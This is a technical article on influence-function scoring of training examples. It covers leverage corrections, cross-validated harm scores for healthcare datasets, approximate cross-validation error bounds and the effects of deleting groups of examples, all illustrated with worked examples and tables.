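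Leverages take more work to compute than influence values, because a single solve for $s$ yields all the influence values, while each $h_i$ requires its own $H^{-1}x_i$. With the direct method, the analyst has already factorised the Hessian, so the extra work is about $np^2$ operations, comparable to building the Hessian. Rubinstein and Hopkins found the additional running time negligible in their experiments. An iterative solver, however, would have to run once per training example. The correction therefore tends to be hardest to compute for very large models, which also tend to need it most.

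### Average leverage is parameters divided by examples

Without a penalty, the leverages of all the training examples add up to the number of parameters. Each $h_i$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $A^{-1}w_ix_ix_i^\top$, and the matrices $w_ix_ix_i^\top$ add up to $A$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^n h_i = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(A^{-1}A\right) = p$$

The average leverage is therefore $p/n$, which is why there should be few parameters per example. The formula understates the movement by an average of 1% with 100 examples per parameter and 50% with two.

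A penalty on the parameters lowers the leverages because it supplies curvature that stays in place when an example leaves. If the data alone give curvatures $c_1,\dots,c_p$ in the Hessian's principal directions and the penalty adds $\lambda$ to each, the sum becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n h_i = \sum_{k=1}^p \frac{c_k}{c_k+\lambda}$$

Statisticians call this sum the effective degrees of freedom. Suppose a model has 100 parameters, and the data give a curvature of 0.1 in half of the directions and 0.001 in the other half. With $\lambda=0.01$, the first 50 directions count as about 45 parameters and the other 50 as about 5, so the model behaves as though it had 50 parameters.

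Damping does not help in the same way, because it plays no part in training. It lowers the calculated leverages without changing how the fitted model responds to a deletion. The leverages should come from the Hessian of the training loss, with its penalty included and nothing added.

A few examples can also have high leverage when the average is low. An example's leverage is at least as large as its share of the curvature in any single direction. In Koh and Liang's hospital case, only the four children contributed to the curvature for the child indicator, so without a penalty their leverages must add up to at least 1. With 127 features and about 20,000 patients, the average leverage is about 0.006, but the four children would average at least 0.25. The plain formula would therefore be least accurate for the children, whose records mattered most in that example.

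### A simulation with twice as many parameters as examples

*Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the numbers of examples and parameters grow in a fixed ratio, the influence estimate approaches $1-h_i$ times the true removal effect. Extra data therefore don't remove the error if the model grows in proportion. The proof assumes normally distributed features, a smooth convex loss and a penalty that makes the whole objective strongly convex. The true effect of one deletion is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the error of the paper's corrected estimate shrinks roughly as $1/n$.

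Their corrected score, Newfluence, differs slightly from the formula above. It moves the parameters by the corrected amount and evaluates the actual loss there, instead of treating the loss as a straight line. For the eight patients, this gives removal effects of −0.115 and +0.051, against exact values of −0.134 and +0.049. The first is less accurate than the plain influence estimate because the Newton step stops short of the refitted bias and no second error offsets the shortfall. Eight patients are a harsh test for a method designed for large datasets. The score describes the effect of removing an example, so a positive value means the example is helpful.

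To test the ranking, they fitted penalised logistic regression to simulated datasets with 250, 500 and 1,000 examples and twice as many features as examples. For each of 100 new test examples, they used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare the ranking by score with the ranking from leave-one-out retraining. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

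| Penalty strength | Average leverage | Agreement with retraining, influence | Agreement with retraining, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average leverages follow from the degrees of freedom that Zou and colleagues report. With the weak penalty, the influence formula kept only about 31% of the movement on average. But a $\tau$ of 0.88 means that it still ordered 94% of the pairs correctly. A ranking can stay mostly correct despite a large error in the scores if the error is similar for every example.

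This simulation should produce similar errors because all the features were independent draws from the same normal distribution, so no example was much more unusual than the rest. Leverage varies more among real records with rare diagnoses or uncommon words, and the agreement could be lower for them.

The strong penalty closed the gap, but it also changed the fitted model. A penalty strong enough to make the leverages small may make the predictions worse, so it is better to choose the penalty by its validation loss and then correct the scores.

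### Tests on images, text and sound

Rubinstein and Hopkins used real data, though they removed sets of examples, whereas Zou and colleagues removed single ones. Rubinstein and Hopkins turned images, emails, film reviews and sound recordings into numerical features, mostly with pretrained networks, and fitted a logistic regression with a mild penalty to each dataset.

| Task | Features | Training examples | Features per example |
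|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |
| Cat or dog | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Car or truck | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Natural or artificial sound | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| Spam or genuine email | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| Dog or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |

For every task except the film reviews, they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set, refitted the model, and compared the change in its predictions and losses with the sum of the removed examples' scores. The removed sets were random examples, clusters of similar examples, or examples from the top of an influence ranking. The plain scores usually underestimated the change. The rescaled scores were close to the retraining results on nearly every dataset, but visibly off for the sound recordings. The results appear as plots without summary error figures, so the improvement is clear but hard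 to quantify.

Two further tests support leverage as the explanation. With all 40,000 film reviews, plain and rescaled scores were similar. When Rubinstein and Hopkins kept the 512 features but sampled fewer and fewer reviews, the plain scores got worse while the rescaled ones stayed much more accurate. On the dog and fish pictures, they strengthened the penalty instead, and the two scores converged.

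They also tried the scores on mislabelled images. They added a test picture of a car or truck to the training set with the wrong label, then estimated how removing it would change the model's output for that picture. The plain formula tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled one came much closer.

This is a demanding test of the plain formula, because an example's effect on its own prediction depends directly on its leverage. It is weaker evidence about finding label errors, because Rubinstein and Hopkins measured whether the estimated effect had the right size but did not report whether the mislabelled picture ranked higher among the training images after rescaling. They don't expect the method to be a secure defence against deliberate sabotage.

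### How the error grows

In their later paper on Newton steps (ICML 2026), Rubinstein and Hopkins work out how fast the errors grow. They analyse logistic regression with $n$ examples, $p$ normally distributed features and $k$ deletions, where $n$ is much larger than both $p^2$ and $k^2$. The table gives the size of the error in the parameters, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Comparison | Random set of $k$ examples | Worst possible set of $k$ examples |
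|---|---|---|
| Newton step against retraining | $kp/n^2$ | $(k^2+kp)/n^2$ |
| Influence against Newton step | $(k^{3/2}p^{1/2}+k^{1/2}p^{3/2})/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}p^{3/2})/n^2$ |
| Summed rescaled scores against Newton step | at most $(kp+k^{3/2}p^{1/2})/n^2$ | at most $(k^2+kp)/n^2$ |

These rates are easier to read as a proportion of the movement they are meant to predict. In this setting, deleting $k$ random examples moves the parameters by about $\sqrt{kp}/n$. Dividing the influence error for random sets by this gives

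$$\frac{p+k}{n}$$

For a single deletion, the relative error of the influence estimate is therefore about $p/n$, which is also the average leverage, while the Newton step's is only about $\sqrt p/n$. With 100 parameters and 100,000 examples, these errors would be roughly 0.1% and 0.01% if the constants are close to one. The rescaled estimate of the parameters is the Newton step when only one example is deleted, so it has the same accuracy.

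The $k/n$ part of the error comes from deleting many examples together, and it matters when deciding how many to remove. Rescaling each score by its own leverage does not fix it, because each leverage is calculated as if all the other examples stay. Rubinstein and Hopkins propose also multiplying the summed scores by $n/(n-k)$. In a simulation with 65,536 examples, 512 features and random deletions, this second correction made the estimates nearly as accurate as the Newton step, and clearly more accurate than rescaling by leverage alone. The extra factor is the same for every example, so it does not change their ranking.

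The analysis has two limits for someone cleaning data. It measures the length of the parameter error but not its direction, and an error affects the validation loss only to the extent that the loss is sensitive to that direction. It also assumes normally distributed features, which Rubinstein and Hopkins chose as a deliberately simple model. A rare patient group like the four children can have much higher leverage than these average rates suggest.

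### When the error changes the ranking

If every example has the same leverage, as the eight patients do, the correction multiplies all the scores by the same number and doesn't change their order. The order can change only when leverages differ, as in a model of two hospital wards.

Suppose the model has one weight per ward and no bias, so it fits each ward separately. The large ward has 80 training patients and the small one has 8, and three quarters of the patients in each are positive. A patient's leverage is then 1/80 in the large ward and 1/8 in the small one. The validation set has 91 positive patients from the large ward and 9 from the small one. The table compares the effects of deleting one negative patient from each ward.

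| Estimate of the removal effect | Large ward | Small ward |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | −0.01138 | −0.01125 |
| Corrected | −0.01152 | −0.01286 |
| Exact | −0.01145 | −0.01202 |

The influence formula ranks the patient from the large ward as slightly more harmful, but retraining and the corrected score both show that the patient from the small ward is more harmful. The average leverage in this model is only 2/88, or about 0.02, so a low ratio of parameters to examples doesn't rule out such reversals.

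At low leverage, though, only near-ties can swap places. If example $a$ has a larger influence value than example $b$ and both are harmful, the correction reverses their order only when

$$\frac{\mathcal{I}_a}{\mathcal{I}_b} < \frac{1-h_a}{1-h_b}$$

If no leverage exceeds 0.05, an example whose influence value is at least 6% larger than another's will always rank above it after accounting for leverage. If some leverages reach 0.8, an example can move above another with up to five times its influence value. The largest leverages are therefore a better guide than the average to how much the ranking could change.

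In Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiment on cat and dog pictures, the plain scores clearly failed to rank the removed sets correctly, because sets chosen in different ways needed different corrections. The rescaled scores remained accurate. Rubinstein and Hopkins also use leverage to explain why influence often underestimates the effects of removing groups but still ranks them well, a puzzle that Koh and three co-authors raised in 2019. When most examples have similar leverages, the scores shrink by similar proportions, so they are too small but stay in roughly the right order.

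The correction never changes the sign of a score, because $1-h_i$ is positive. A filter that deletes every example with a positive influence value would delete the same examples with or without the correction, but one that deletes the top 5% might delete different ones. The corrected values no longer have to sum to zero, so the zero-sum check on the arithmetic should come before the rescaling.

The examples that move up the ranking have unusual features or uncertain predictions, both of which raise leverage. A mislabelled example needs little correction if the model confidently predicts a different label, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. However, a model with many parameters can partly fit the wrong label, so that its prediction is no longer confident and the example's leverage rises.

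In medical data, records with unusual features often come from rare kinds of patients. The correction estimates more accurately how deleting these records would change the validation loss, but it also puts more of them near the top of a deletion list, so it becomes more important to inspect them before deleting anything.

### Checking six healthcare datasets

The six training sets that Valeriano and colleagues scored span almost the whole range from negligible to severe error. With five folds, each scoring model is trained on only four fifths of the data, and balancing the classes discards more examples. Both steps raise the ratio of features to examples. To choose how much to filter, they first set aside 30% of the data and scored the rest, so the ratios were higher still at that stage.

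| Training set | Features | Examples | Ratio with four fifths of the data | After balancing the classes | While choosing the filter, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue hospitalisation | 37 | 29,920 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Severe COVID-19 | 20 | 1,432 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Specialist consultations | 1,047 | 19,355 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Heart disease | 23 | 205 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
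| Lymphography | 35 | 102 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Biological response of molecules | 1,777 | 2,624 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.32 |

For the dengue data, the correction would change a typical score by about 0.2%, so it could affect only patients with very rare combinations of features. The consultation data have 28 times as many features, most of them from a language model's numerical summary of the doctor's request, but they also have many patients. An average error of 7% to 11% would mostly change the order of examples with similar scores.

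Lymphography has only 35 features, fewer than the dengue data, but its scoring models are fitted to only about 47 to 82 examples. The molecule models have more parameters than examples while the filter is being chosen. Without a penalty, the Hessian then has no inverse and the loss usually has no minimum, so usable scores must depend on a penalty or on damping.

A penalty lowers the average leverage below these ratios, possibly by a lot, but Valeriano and colleagues don't report how strong a penalty their scoring model used. Anyone repeating the calculation can compute the leverages in each fold. If the largest are below about 0.05, the plain scores will do. Otherwise the analyst should rescale the scores before combining the folds, or use fewer features and score the examples again.

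High leverage may also help to explain why influence filtering so often did no better than deleting nothing on the three benchmark datasets (the last three rows of the table). It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the heart disease data has the lowest ratio of the three, yet both tests on it favoured no deletion.

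## Scoring examples across cross-validation folds

Every influence value depends on a validation gradient, so an analyst has to decide where the validation examples come from. The training set itself won't do. If $V$ is the average training loss $R$, its gradient at the fitted parameters is zero, and so is the influence of every example:

$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\nabla R(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} g_i = 0$$

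Exact retraining can't identify harmful examples from training loss either. The fitted parameters already minimise the average loss over the full training set, so refitting without an example can only raise that loss or leave it unchanged. In the eight-patient model, deleting a negative patient raises the average loss over all eight from 0.562 to 0.602. The average over the remaining seven falls to 0.410, but mostly because it no longer includes the deleted patient, whose outcome was badly predicted.

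If training includes a penalty and $V$ leaves it out, the values are no longer zero. They then measure how strongly each example pushes the parameters against the penalty, not how well the model generalises.

An analyst with no held-out data can still compute self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss. This is $-g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$, which is never positive for a strictly convex loss, because up-weighting an example helps the model fit it. Its magnitude measures how strongly the example affects the fitted model, but its sign is the same for good and bad examples.

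### Twenty-five scoring runs

Cross-validation provides the held-out examples. Valeriano and colleagues, whose study appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026, use it to give each training example a single harm score:

1. Split the data into five folds and hold one out.
2. Discard random examples of the larger class until the two classes are equal, then fit a logistic regression.
3. Compute each training example's influence on the held-out fold's loss and flip the sign (the direction of the result is unclear, as discussed earlier).
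4. Multiply the scores by the held-out fold's average log-loss.
5. Rescale them to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the smallest score and dividing by the range.
6. Do this for each fold, repeat everything with five random seeds, and average the results of the 25 runs.

They built this score as a baseline for comparison with instance hardness, and say themselves that it needs further evaluation and validation.

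An example has no influence score in a run that holds it out, because the model was not fitted to it. Each example is held out once per repeat, so it can have a score in at most 20 of the 25 runs. Hardness is calculated from predictions on held-out examples, so each example has five predictions, one per repeat.

Balancing the classes further reduces the number of scores for each example in the larger class. In the severe COVID-19 data, 36.7% of the patients are positive, so a negative patient is kept with probability 0.58 and gets about 12 scores on average. Valeriano and colleagues note that some examples may never be selected, and they add another influence-estimation step to cover these, but don't describe it. The step should rarely be needed on their datasets. Even in the heart disease data, the most imbalanced of the six, a given majority patient has less than a one-in-a-million chance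 of missing all 20 runs if each run draws a fresh sample. With 5% positives, though, about a third of the majority class would never get a score.

If the program counts missing runs as zeros and divides by 25, a patient's score depends partly on how often the random draw included that patient. For the negative COVID-19 patients, this alone would make the scores vary by about 19%. Dividing each patient's total by the number of runs that produced a score for that patient avoids the problem.

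### Rescaling to between 0 and 1

Rescaling preserves the order of examples within a run, but it removes the zero point that separates harmful examples from helpful ones. In the eight-patient model with a positive validation patient, the influence values of +1.0 and −0.33 become 1 and 0, and the old zero becomes 0.25. In another run the old zero could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.4 might belong to a harmful example in one run and a helpful example in the next.

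Rescaling also discards the size of the effects. With nine positive validation patients to one negative, the values in the eight-patient model are smaller, +0.6 and −0.2, but rescaling still turns them into 1 and 0. A run in which no example matters much therefore counts as much as one with large effects. If the validation patients have the same mix as the training patients, all the values are zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

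A few extreme scores can leave all the others very close together after rescaling to the range 0 to 1. In Koh and Liang's hospital case, four children's records far outweigh the rest. Suppose three of them score +35, the fourth scores −35, and the other 20,000 or so patients score between −1 and +1. After rescaling, all the other patients lie between 0.486 and 0.514.

This would do little harm if every run had the same extremes, but the runs have different training sets, so their extremes can differ. Suppose a single outlier scores +35 whenever it is in the training set, and the other examples score between −1 and +1. In the four runs per repeat that include the outlier, the other examples fall in the bottom 6% of the scale. In the run that holds it out, they spread over the whole scale, so this run accounts for about 80% of the difference between two typical examples' averages. It may also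 be the least representative run, because an outlier that the model predicts badly has a large effect on the held-out fold's gradient.

Averaging rescaled scores can rank a helpful example as more harmful than a harmful one. In this table, a positive score means an example is harmful, and examples other than these two set the range used for rescaling in each run.

| | Range of raw scores | Example A, raw | Example B, raw | A, rescaled | B, rescaled |
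|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | −1 to +9 | +1.0 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Run 2 | −1 to +1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Average | | +0.45 | −0.10 | 0.325 | 0.35 |

Example A is harmful on average and B is slightly helpful, but a filter that uses the rescaled scores would delete B first.

Valeriano and colleagues rescale the influence score to the same range as hardness. They don't need this for filtering, since they remove a chosen percentage of each class and only the order within the class matters.

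### Weighting by the fold's loss

Valeriano and colleagues multiply the scores by the fold's log-loss so that folds with worse predictions count for more. Whether this has any effect depends on when they rescale. If they rescale each run separately, the weight $c$ cancels:

$$\frac{c\,x_i - c\,x_{\min}}{c\,x_{\max} - c\,x_{\min}} = \frac{x_i - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Rescaling preserves the weight only if the scores from several runs are pooled first, and the paper's description doesn't make clear whether they are. Pooling all 25 runs would also avoid the reversal in the table, because every score would go through the same transformation.

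Weighting each fold's influence by its validation loss $V$ is hard to justify, even when the weight affects the result. The influence formula already contains the validation examples' prediction errors, so a badly predicted fold tends to produce larger values without the weight. By the chain rule, multiplying the influence on $V$ by $V$ gives the influence on $\tfrac12V^2$. The weighted average therefore measures harm to the squared fold losses, which puts extra emphasis on the worst folds.

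Those folds are often the worst only by chance. If the losses of individual patients have a standard deviation of 0.5, a fold's average loss has a standard error of about 0.006 in the dengue data, which has about 6,000 patients per fold, and 0.08 in the heart disease data, which has 41. The weights would hardly differ in the dengue data, and in the heart disease data they would differ mostly because of which patients happened to be in which fold.

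### What is left after averaging

Averaging scores over the five folds brings back part of the problem with using the training loss. The held-out folds together make up the whole training set, so their gradients cancel out at the parameters fitted to all the data. An example that looks harmful to one fold therefore tends to look helpful to others, and its average score can be much smaller than its individual scores.

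The constant-prediction model makes it possible to see what remains. Take the labels 1, 3, 5 and 7, and split them into two halves in each of the three possible ways. Each half serves once as the training set and once as the validation set. These are the influence values under squared error:

| Halves | Label 1 | Label 3 | Label 5 | Label 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 5, 7 | +8 | −8 | −8 | +8 |
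| 1, 5 and 3, 7 | +8 | −8 | −8 | +8 |
| 1, 7 and 3, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +5.3 | −5.3 | −5.3 | +5.3 |

Both extreme labels look harmful, although they pull the mean in opposite directions. For this model with folds of equal size, an example's average score over all possible splits is proportional to its label's squared distance from the mean minus the average squared distance, so it gives the same ranking as the size of self-influence. This makes sense because, without outside information about the right answer, the main objection to a label is that it makes the fitted mean less stable.

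With large folds, reaching this average takes a great many repeats. For a label two standard deviations from the mean, the random variation left after five repeats is about 25 times as large as the average effect with folds of 6,000 examples, and about twice as large with folds of 41. A ranking based on five repeats would then mostly reflect which examples happened to share a fold.

Logistic regression with many features is less extreme, because the effect can build up over many parameters. A penalty, or balancing the training data but not the held-out fold, also leaves a systematic gradient that doesn't cancel. Still, an analyst should check whether five repeats are enough, for example by splitting the repeats into two groups and comparing their rankings. If the rankings disagree, more repeats are needed, which is usually practical because each run takes only one fit and one linear solve.

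### A simpler score

Valeriano and colleagues do not report the strength of the penalty, whether they rescaled each run separately, whether they also balanced the held-out fold, or how they averaged incomplete scores. All of these affect the ranking. The code in their RefineAI repository should settle these points as well as the sign. Five of the six datasets are public, so others can also recompute the scores in different ways and compare the rankings. The sixth, a set of specialist consultation records, is unavailable because it may contain sensitive information.

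An analyst starting afresh can avoid most of these questions by leaving steps out:

1. Keep the raw, signed influence values. If the training sets differ in size, divide each value by minus the number of training examples to get an estimated removal effect, and correct for leverage where it is high.
2. Average each example's scores within a repeat, using only the runs whose training set included it. This gives one number per repeat.
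3. Report the mean of these numbers, their standard deviation, the share that are harmful, and the number of runs behind them.

The analyst can give the smaller class more weight in the training loss instead of discarding examples from the larger class. Every example then gets all 20 scores from five repeats of cross-validation. The analyst must also use the same weights when computing the examples' gradients and the Hessian.

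The spread helps separate consistent harm from chance. Suppose two examples both have a mean influence value of +0.3 over five repeats, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for one and 0.9 for the other. The standard errors are then about 0.04 and 0.40, so only the first example is clearly harmful across splits.

These standard errors don't cover the uncertainty from having only one sample of patients. Every repeat uses the same records, and two training sets from different repeats share 80% of their examples on average, so the 25 runs aren't independent measurements. A low spread means that the score doesn't depend much on the split, but it could still change with new patients.

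### Keeping a test set out of the scores

Harmful deletions can look beneficial when they are tested on the same examples used to choose them. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so no model can do better than predicting 0.5 for every patient. The training set has 50 positive and 50 negative patients, and the validation set has 13 positives and 7 negatives. A split at least that uneven occurs about a quarter of the time.

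For a model with only a bias, every negative training patient looks harmful. Deleting 23 of them moves the predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.65 and lowers the validation loss from 0.693 to 0.647, but the expected loss on new patients rises to 0.740. The validation loss falls only because the deletions fit the training set to chance features of the validation set.

Cross-validated scores still carry this danger, since every example has helped to score the others. If the analyst deletes the highest-ranked examples and runs cross-validation again on the rest, the result is too optimistic because the remaining examples helped to determine which ones were deleted, and because the deleted ones, which may be the hardest to predict, no longer count towards the loss. If 95 of 100 examples have a held-out loss of 0.3 and five have a loss of 3, the average is 0.435. Deleting the five lowers it to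 0.3 even if the model's predictions don't change.

To guard against this, Valeriano and colleagues choose how much to filter using the 30% of the data left out of the scoring, averaging over five random splits. They then apply the chosen filter to all the training data, train the final model on the result, and test it on examples used neither for scoring nor for choosing the filter. For the model trained on dengue records from 2023, the test set consists of patients from the first weeks of 2024. This is a stronger test than a random split because it also reflects changes between the two years.

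A separate test set can be too small to be informative. The one for lymphography has 46 examples, so a single extra error changes the accuracy by about two percentage points. Nested cross-validation makes better use of small datasets. An outer loop holds out each fold in turn for testing, and the analyst carries out the whole procedure on the remaining folds, including filling in missing values, tuning the penalty, scoring examples, choosing the cut-off and deleting examples. With five outer folds and 25 scoring runs in each, scoring takes 125 model fits, and choosing the cut-off takes more.

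### Using influence to replace the refits

Influence values can also be used to avoid the refits of cross-validation. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model without each example in turn and averages the losses on the omitted examples. Instead of refitting, the analyst can estimate each set of parameters from the full fit:

$$\hat\theta_{-i} \approx \hat\theta + \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i$$

The loss on example $i$ at these parameters approximates its held-out loss. A Newton step gives a more accurate approximation. The aim is to estimate one number, the model's average loss on new data.

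For the eight patients, both versions land between the training loss and the exact answer:

| Estimate of the average loss | Value |
|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.562 |
| Leave-one-out, influence | 0.695 |
| Leave-one-out, Newton step | 0.715 |
| Leave-one-out, refitting | 0.739 |

*A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in 50 simulated datasets with 100 features. The influence estimate was consistently lower than the exact leave-one-out loss, but the difference was small compared with the gap between either of them and the training loss. Computing the influence estimate was also about ten times faster than refitting.

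They also prove a general error bound. Let $\delta$ be an upper limit on how much a deletion changes the average gradient and the average Hessian, anywhere in the allowed range of parameters. If the loss is smooth, the Hessian is safely invertible and $\delta$ is small enough, the error in the estimated parameters is at most a constant times $\delta^2$. If the individual gradients and Hessians are bounded, deleting a fixed number of examples from $n$ changes these averages by an amount proportional to $1/n$, so the bound shrinks as $1/n^2$. If only the average squares of the gradients and Hessians are bounded, the guaranteed rate is $1/n$.

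Wilson, Kasy and Mackey (2020), in *Approximate Cross-validation*, bound the error in the final cross-validation loss instead. Their bound also shrinks as 1/$n^2$, but $n$ is the number of folds, which equals the number of examples only in leave-one-out cross-validation. The bound holds for both the influence-function approximation and the Newton step, provided the loss keeps some curvature when a fold is removed, the curvature doesn't change too abruptly, and the gradients are not too large on average. Logistic regression with a squared penalty meets these conditions.

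The same constants apply to every penalty strength under consideration, so the approximation can also be used to choose the penalty. Under some further conditions, the chosen model's parameters differ from those that exact cross-validation would select by order $1/n$, which is usually small next to the parameters' statistical error of order $1/\sqrt n$.

### Why five folds are different

Neither rate is very informative about five-fold cross-validation. In Giordano and colleagues' bound, leaving out a fifth of the examples removes about a fifth of the curvature, however large the dataset is, so $\delta$ doesn't shrink. Wilson and colleagues' rate depends on the number of folds, which stays at five. The constants get smaller as the folds grow, because the average gradient over a large fold is close to zero. But the gap between the cross-validation loss and the training loss, which the method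 has to estimate, shrinks too.

In the constant-prediction model, where the error can be calculated exactly, the influence estimate for leaving out one of five folds moves the fitted mean by only four fifths of the correct distance. It therefore recovers 78% of the gap between the training loss and the five-fold cross-validation loss, whether there are 50 examples or 50,000. For leave-one-out with 1,000 examples, it recovers 99.9%. Multiplying the movement by 5/4, the $n/(n-k)$ correction for deleting $k$ examples together, removes the error completely in this model but would remove only part of it for logistic regression.

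Approximation would also save little time, because five-fold cross-validation takes only five refits. For a small logistic regression, these are so quick that the time saved doesn't justify the approximation error. Leave-one-out cross-validation on the dengue data, by contrast, would take almost 30,000 refits.

Even for leave-one-out, the good error rates assume that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow. Stephenson and Broderick (2020) point out in *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees* that the constants in Giordano and colleagues' bound depend on the number of parameters in an unknown way. They simulated logistic regression with a squared penalty on 500 to 5,000 examples. Both the influence-function approximation and the Newton step were much less accurate with one parameter per ten examples than with two parameters in total.

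The choice of solver matters more for the cross-validation estimate than for ranking examples. Stephenson and Broderick found that a stochastic solver of the kind Koh and Liang used could make the estimate ten times less accurate than an exact solution would. Such a solver may still identify the most influential examples, since that requires only the relative sizes of their influences.

The initial fit must also be close to the minimum. In a study of gene activity in mice infected with influenza, Giordano and colleagues fitted a model with about 39,000 parameters. Some standard optimisers stopped where the gradient was still fairly large, and the approximation was poor at those points. A more precise optimiser fixed this. Computing the Hessian then took about 360 seconds, while exact cross-validation took up to ten times as long when many time points were left out.

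### Penalties with kinks

The lasso, which is popular when there are many features, penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. The penalty has a kink at zero, so the Hessian doesn't exist there. The usual workaround is to keep the zero weights at zero and apply the influence formula or the Newton step to the others. Stephenson and Broderick prove that, under certain conditions, refits that leave out one example very probably have the same set of nonzero weights as the full fit. The approximation's accuracy then depends on the number of nonzero weights, not the total number of weights.

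The workaround can fail when deleting an example changes which weights are zero. Wilson and colleagues construct a one-parameter case where the influence version's error is of order $1/n$ instead of $1/n^2$. They also tested logistic regression with a lasso penalty on 150 examples and 151 parameters. As the penalty got weaker, the influence version became so inaccurate that using it would have led to a badly wrong choice of penalty, and the Newton version's error exceeded 100%.

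Their alternative approximates the loss by a quadratic but keeps the penalty exact, so weights can move to zero or away from it. It stayed much closer to exact cross-validation in the same test. They also used it to estimate which variables are related in three biological datasets, where it was 14 to 27 times faster than refitting and had average errors below 2%. Halving the penalty on one of these datasets raised the error to about 14%, because the loss then had less curvature.

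In October 2026, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions*, explained why the workaround often succeeds even when the set of nonzero weights does change. They let the numbers of examples and parameters grow in proportion, and study the lasso and related penalties, always combined with a squared penalty. Deleting one example changes the status of at most about $\sqrt n$ weights, up to logarithmic factors, which is a vanishing share of the total. The expected error that this adds to the leave-one-out loss is at most of order

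$$\frac{(\log n)^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}$$

The best comparable rate from earlier work on changes in the nonzero weights was about $n^{-1/24}$, which is of little practical use. With a million examples and constants of one, it would give an error of about 0.56, compared with roughly 0.05 for the new bound. The theory assumes normally distributed features and a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss. It covers only the error from fixing the zero weights, and relies on earlier results for the error of the Newton step.

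This is nearly as good as the data allow for estimating a model's average loss, because exact leave-one-out also has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, but it is not enough to justify a ranking of harmful examples. In the setting that Zou and colleagues studied, where the number of parameters also grows in proportion to the number of examples, the effect of deleting one example is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, so an error within this bound could be as large as the effect. Someone who scores examples with a lasso model should therefore refit it without some of the top-ranked examples and check whether the predicted effects are right.

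## Deciding how many examples to remove

An analyst can use an influence ranking to choose the first example to delete, but not to decide when to stop or whether the top ten examples are the best ten to delete together. Trying every set is rarely practical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten examples out of 100. The influence estimate for a set is the sum of the estimates for its members, so the usual shortcut is to add up the scores, even though the real effects of deletion don't add up this way.

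### Three copies of a bad record

Suppose a model predicts each label as a slope times one feature $x$ and minimises squared error. Ten training examples are correct, with $x=1$ and a label of 1, so the right slope is 1. An eleventh has $x=1$ and a mistyped label of −5. Another bad record, with $x=5$ and a label of 0, appears three times because of an import error. The fitted slope is 0.058, and the loss on a correct validation example with $x=1$ is 0.887.

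| Deleted examples | Slope after refitting | Actual change in validation loss | Sum of influence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.082 | −0.044 | −0.032 |
| The −5 | 0.118 | −0.109 | −0.111 |
| The −5 and two copies | 0.286 | −0.377 | −0.174 |
| All three copies | 0.455 | −0.590 | −0.096 |
| All four | 1 | −0.887 | −0.206 |

Deleting one copy lowers the loss by only 5%, because the other two keep the slope close to zero. Deleting the top three examples in the ranking removes the −5 and two copies, but deleting all three copies would lower the loss much more.

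Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this amplification and give an exact formula for least squares. If an example with leverage $h$ appears $c$ times, deleting all the copies changes a prediction by

$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times as much as deleting one. Here $h$ is 0.29 and $c$ is 3, so the ratio is 16.6. It grows without limit as the copies' combined leverage approaches 1.

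Examples can also look more harmful separately than they are together. In the constant-prediction model with training labels 1, 2, 9 and 9 and a validation label of 3, deleting either 9 lowers the loss from 5.06 to 1. Deleting both lowers it only to 2.25, because the prediction then falls too far below 3. Adding the two separate effects predicts a loss of −3.06, which is impossible for squared error. Hu and colleagues prove that a set can have a smaller effect than one of its members even on a linear prediction, where the curvature of the validation loss is not involved.

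Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for the curvature of the validation loss. Let $\delta$ be the estimated movement of the parameters when the whole set $S$ is deleted, and $H_V$ the Hessian of the validation loss. The estimated effect becomes

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\mathcal{I}_i+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_V\,\delta$$

For the two 9s, this changes the estimate from −8.4 to −4.9, which is closer to the true −2.8. But with a convex validation loss, the extra term is never negative, so it can only shrink a predicted benefit. For the three copies, it moves the estimate slightly further from the true value, from −0.096 to −0.093, because the main error there is in the estimated movement of the parameters. Heo and colleagues tested the method on groups of similar examples in six combinations of dataset and model, including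 logistic regression. In all six, its ranking of the groups matched the ranking from retraining better than plain influence did, with rank correlation rising by up to 0.67.

### How well summed scores rank groups

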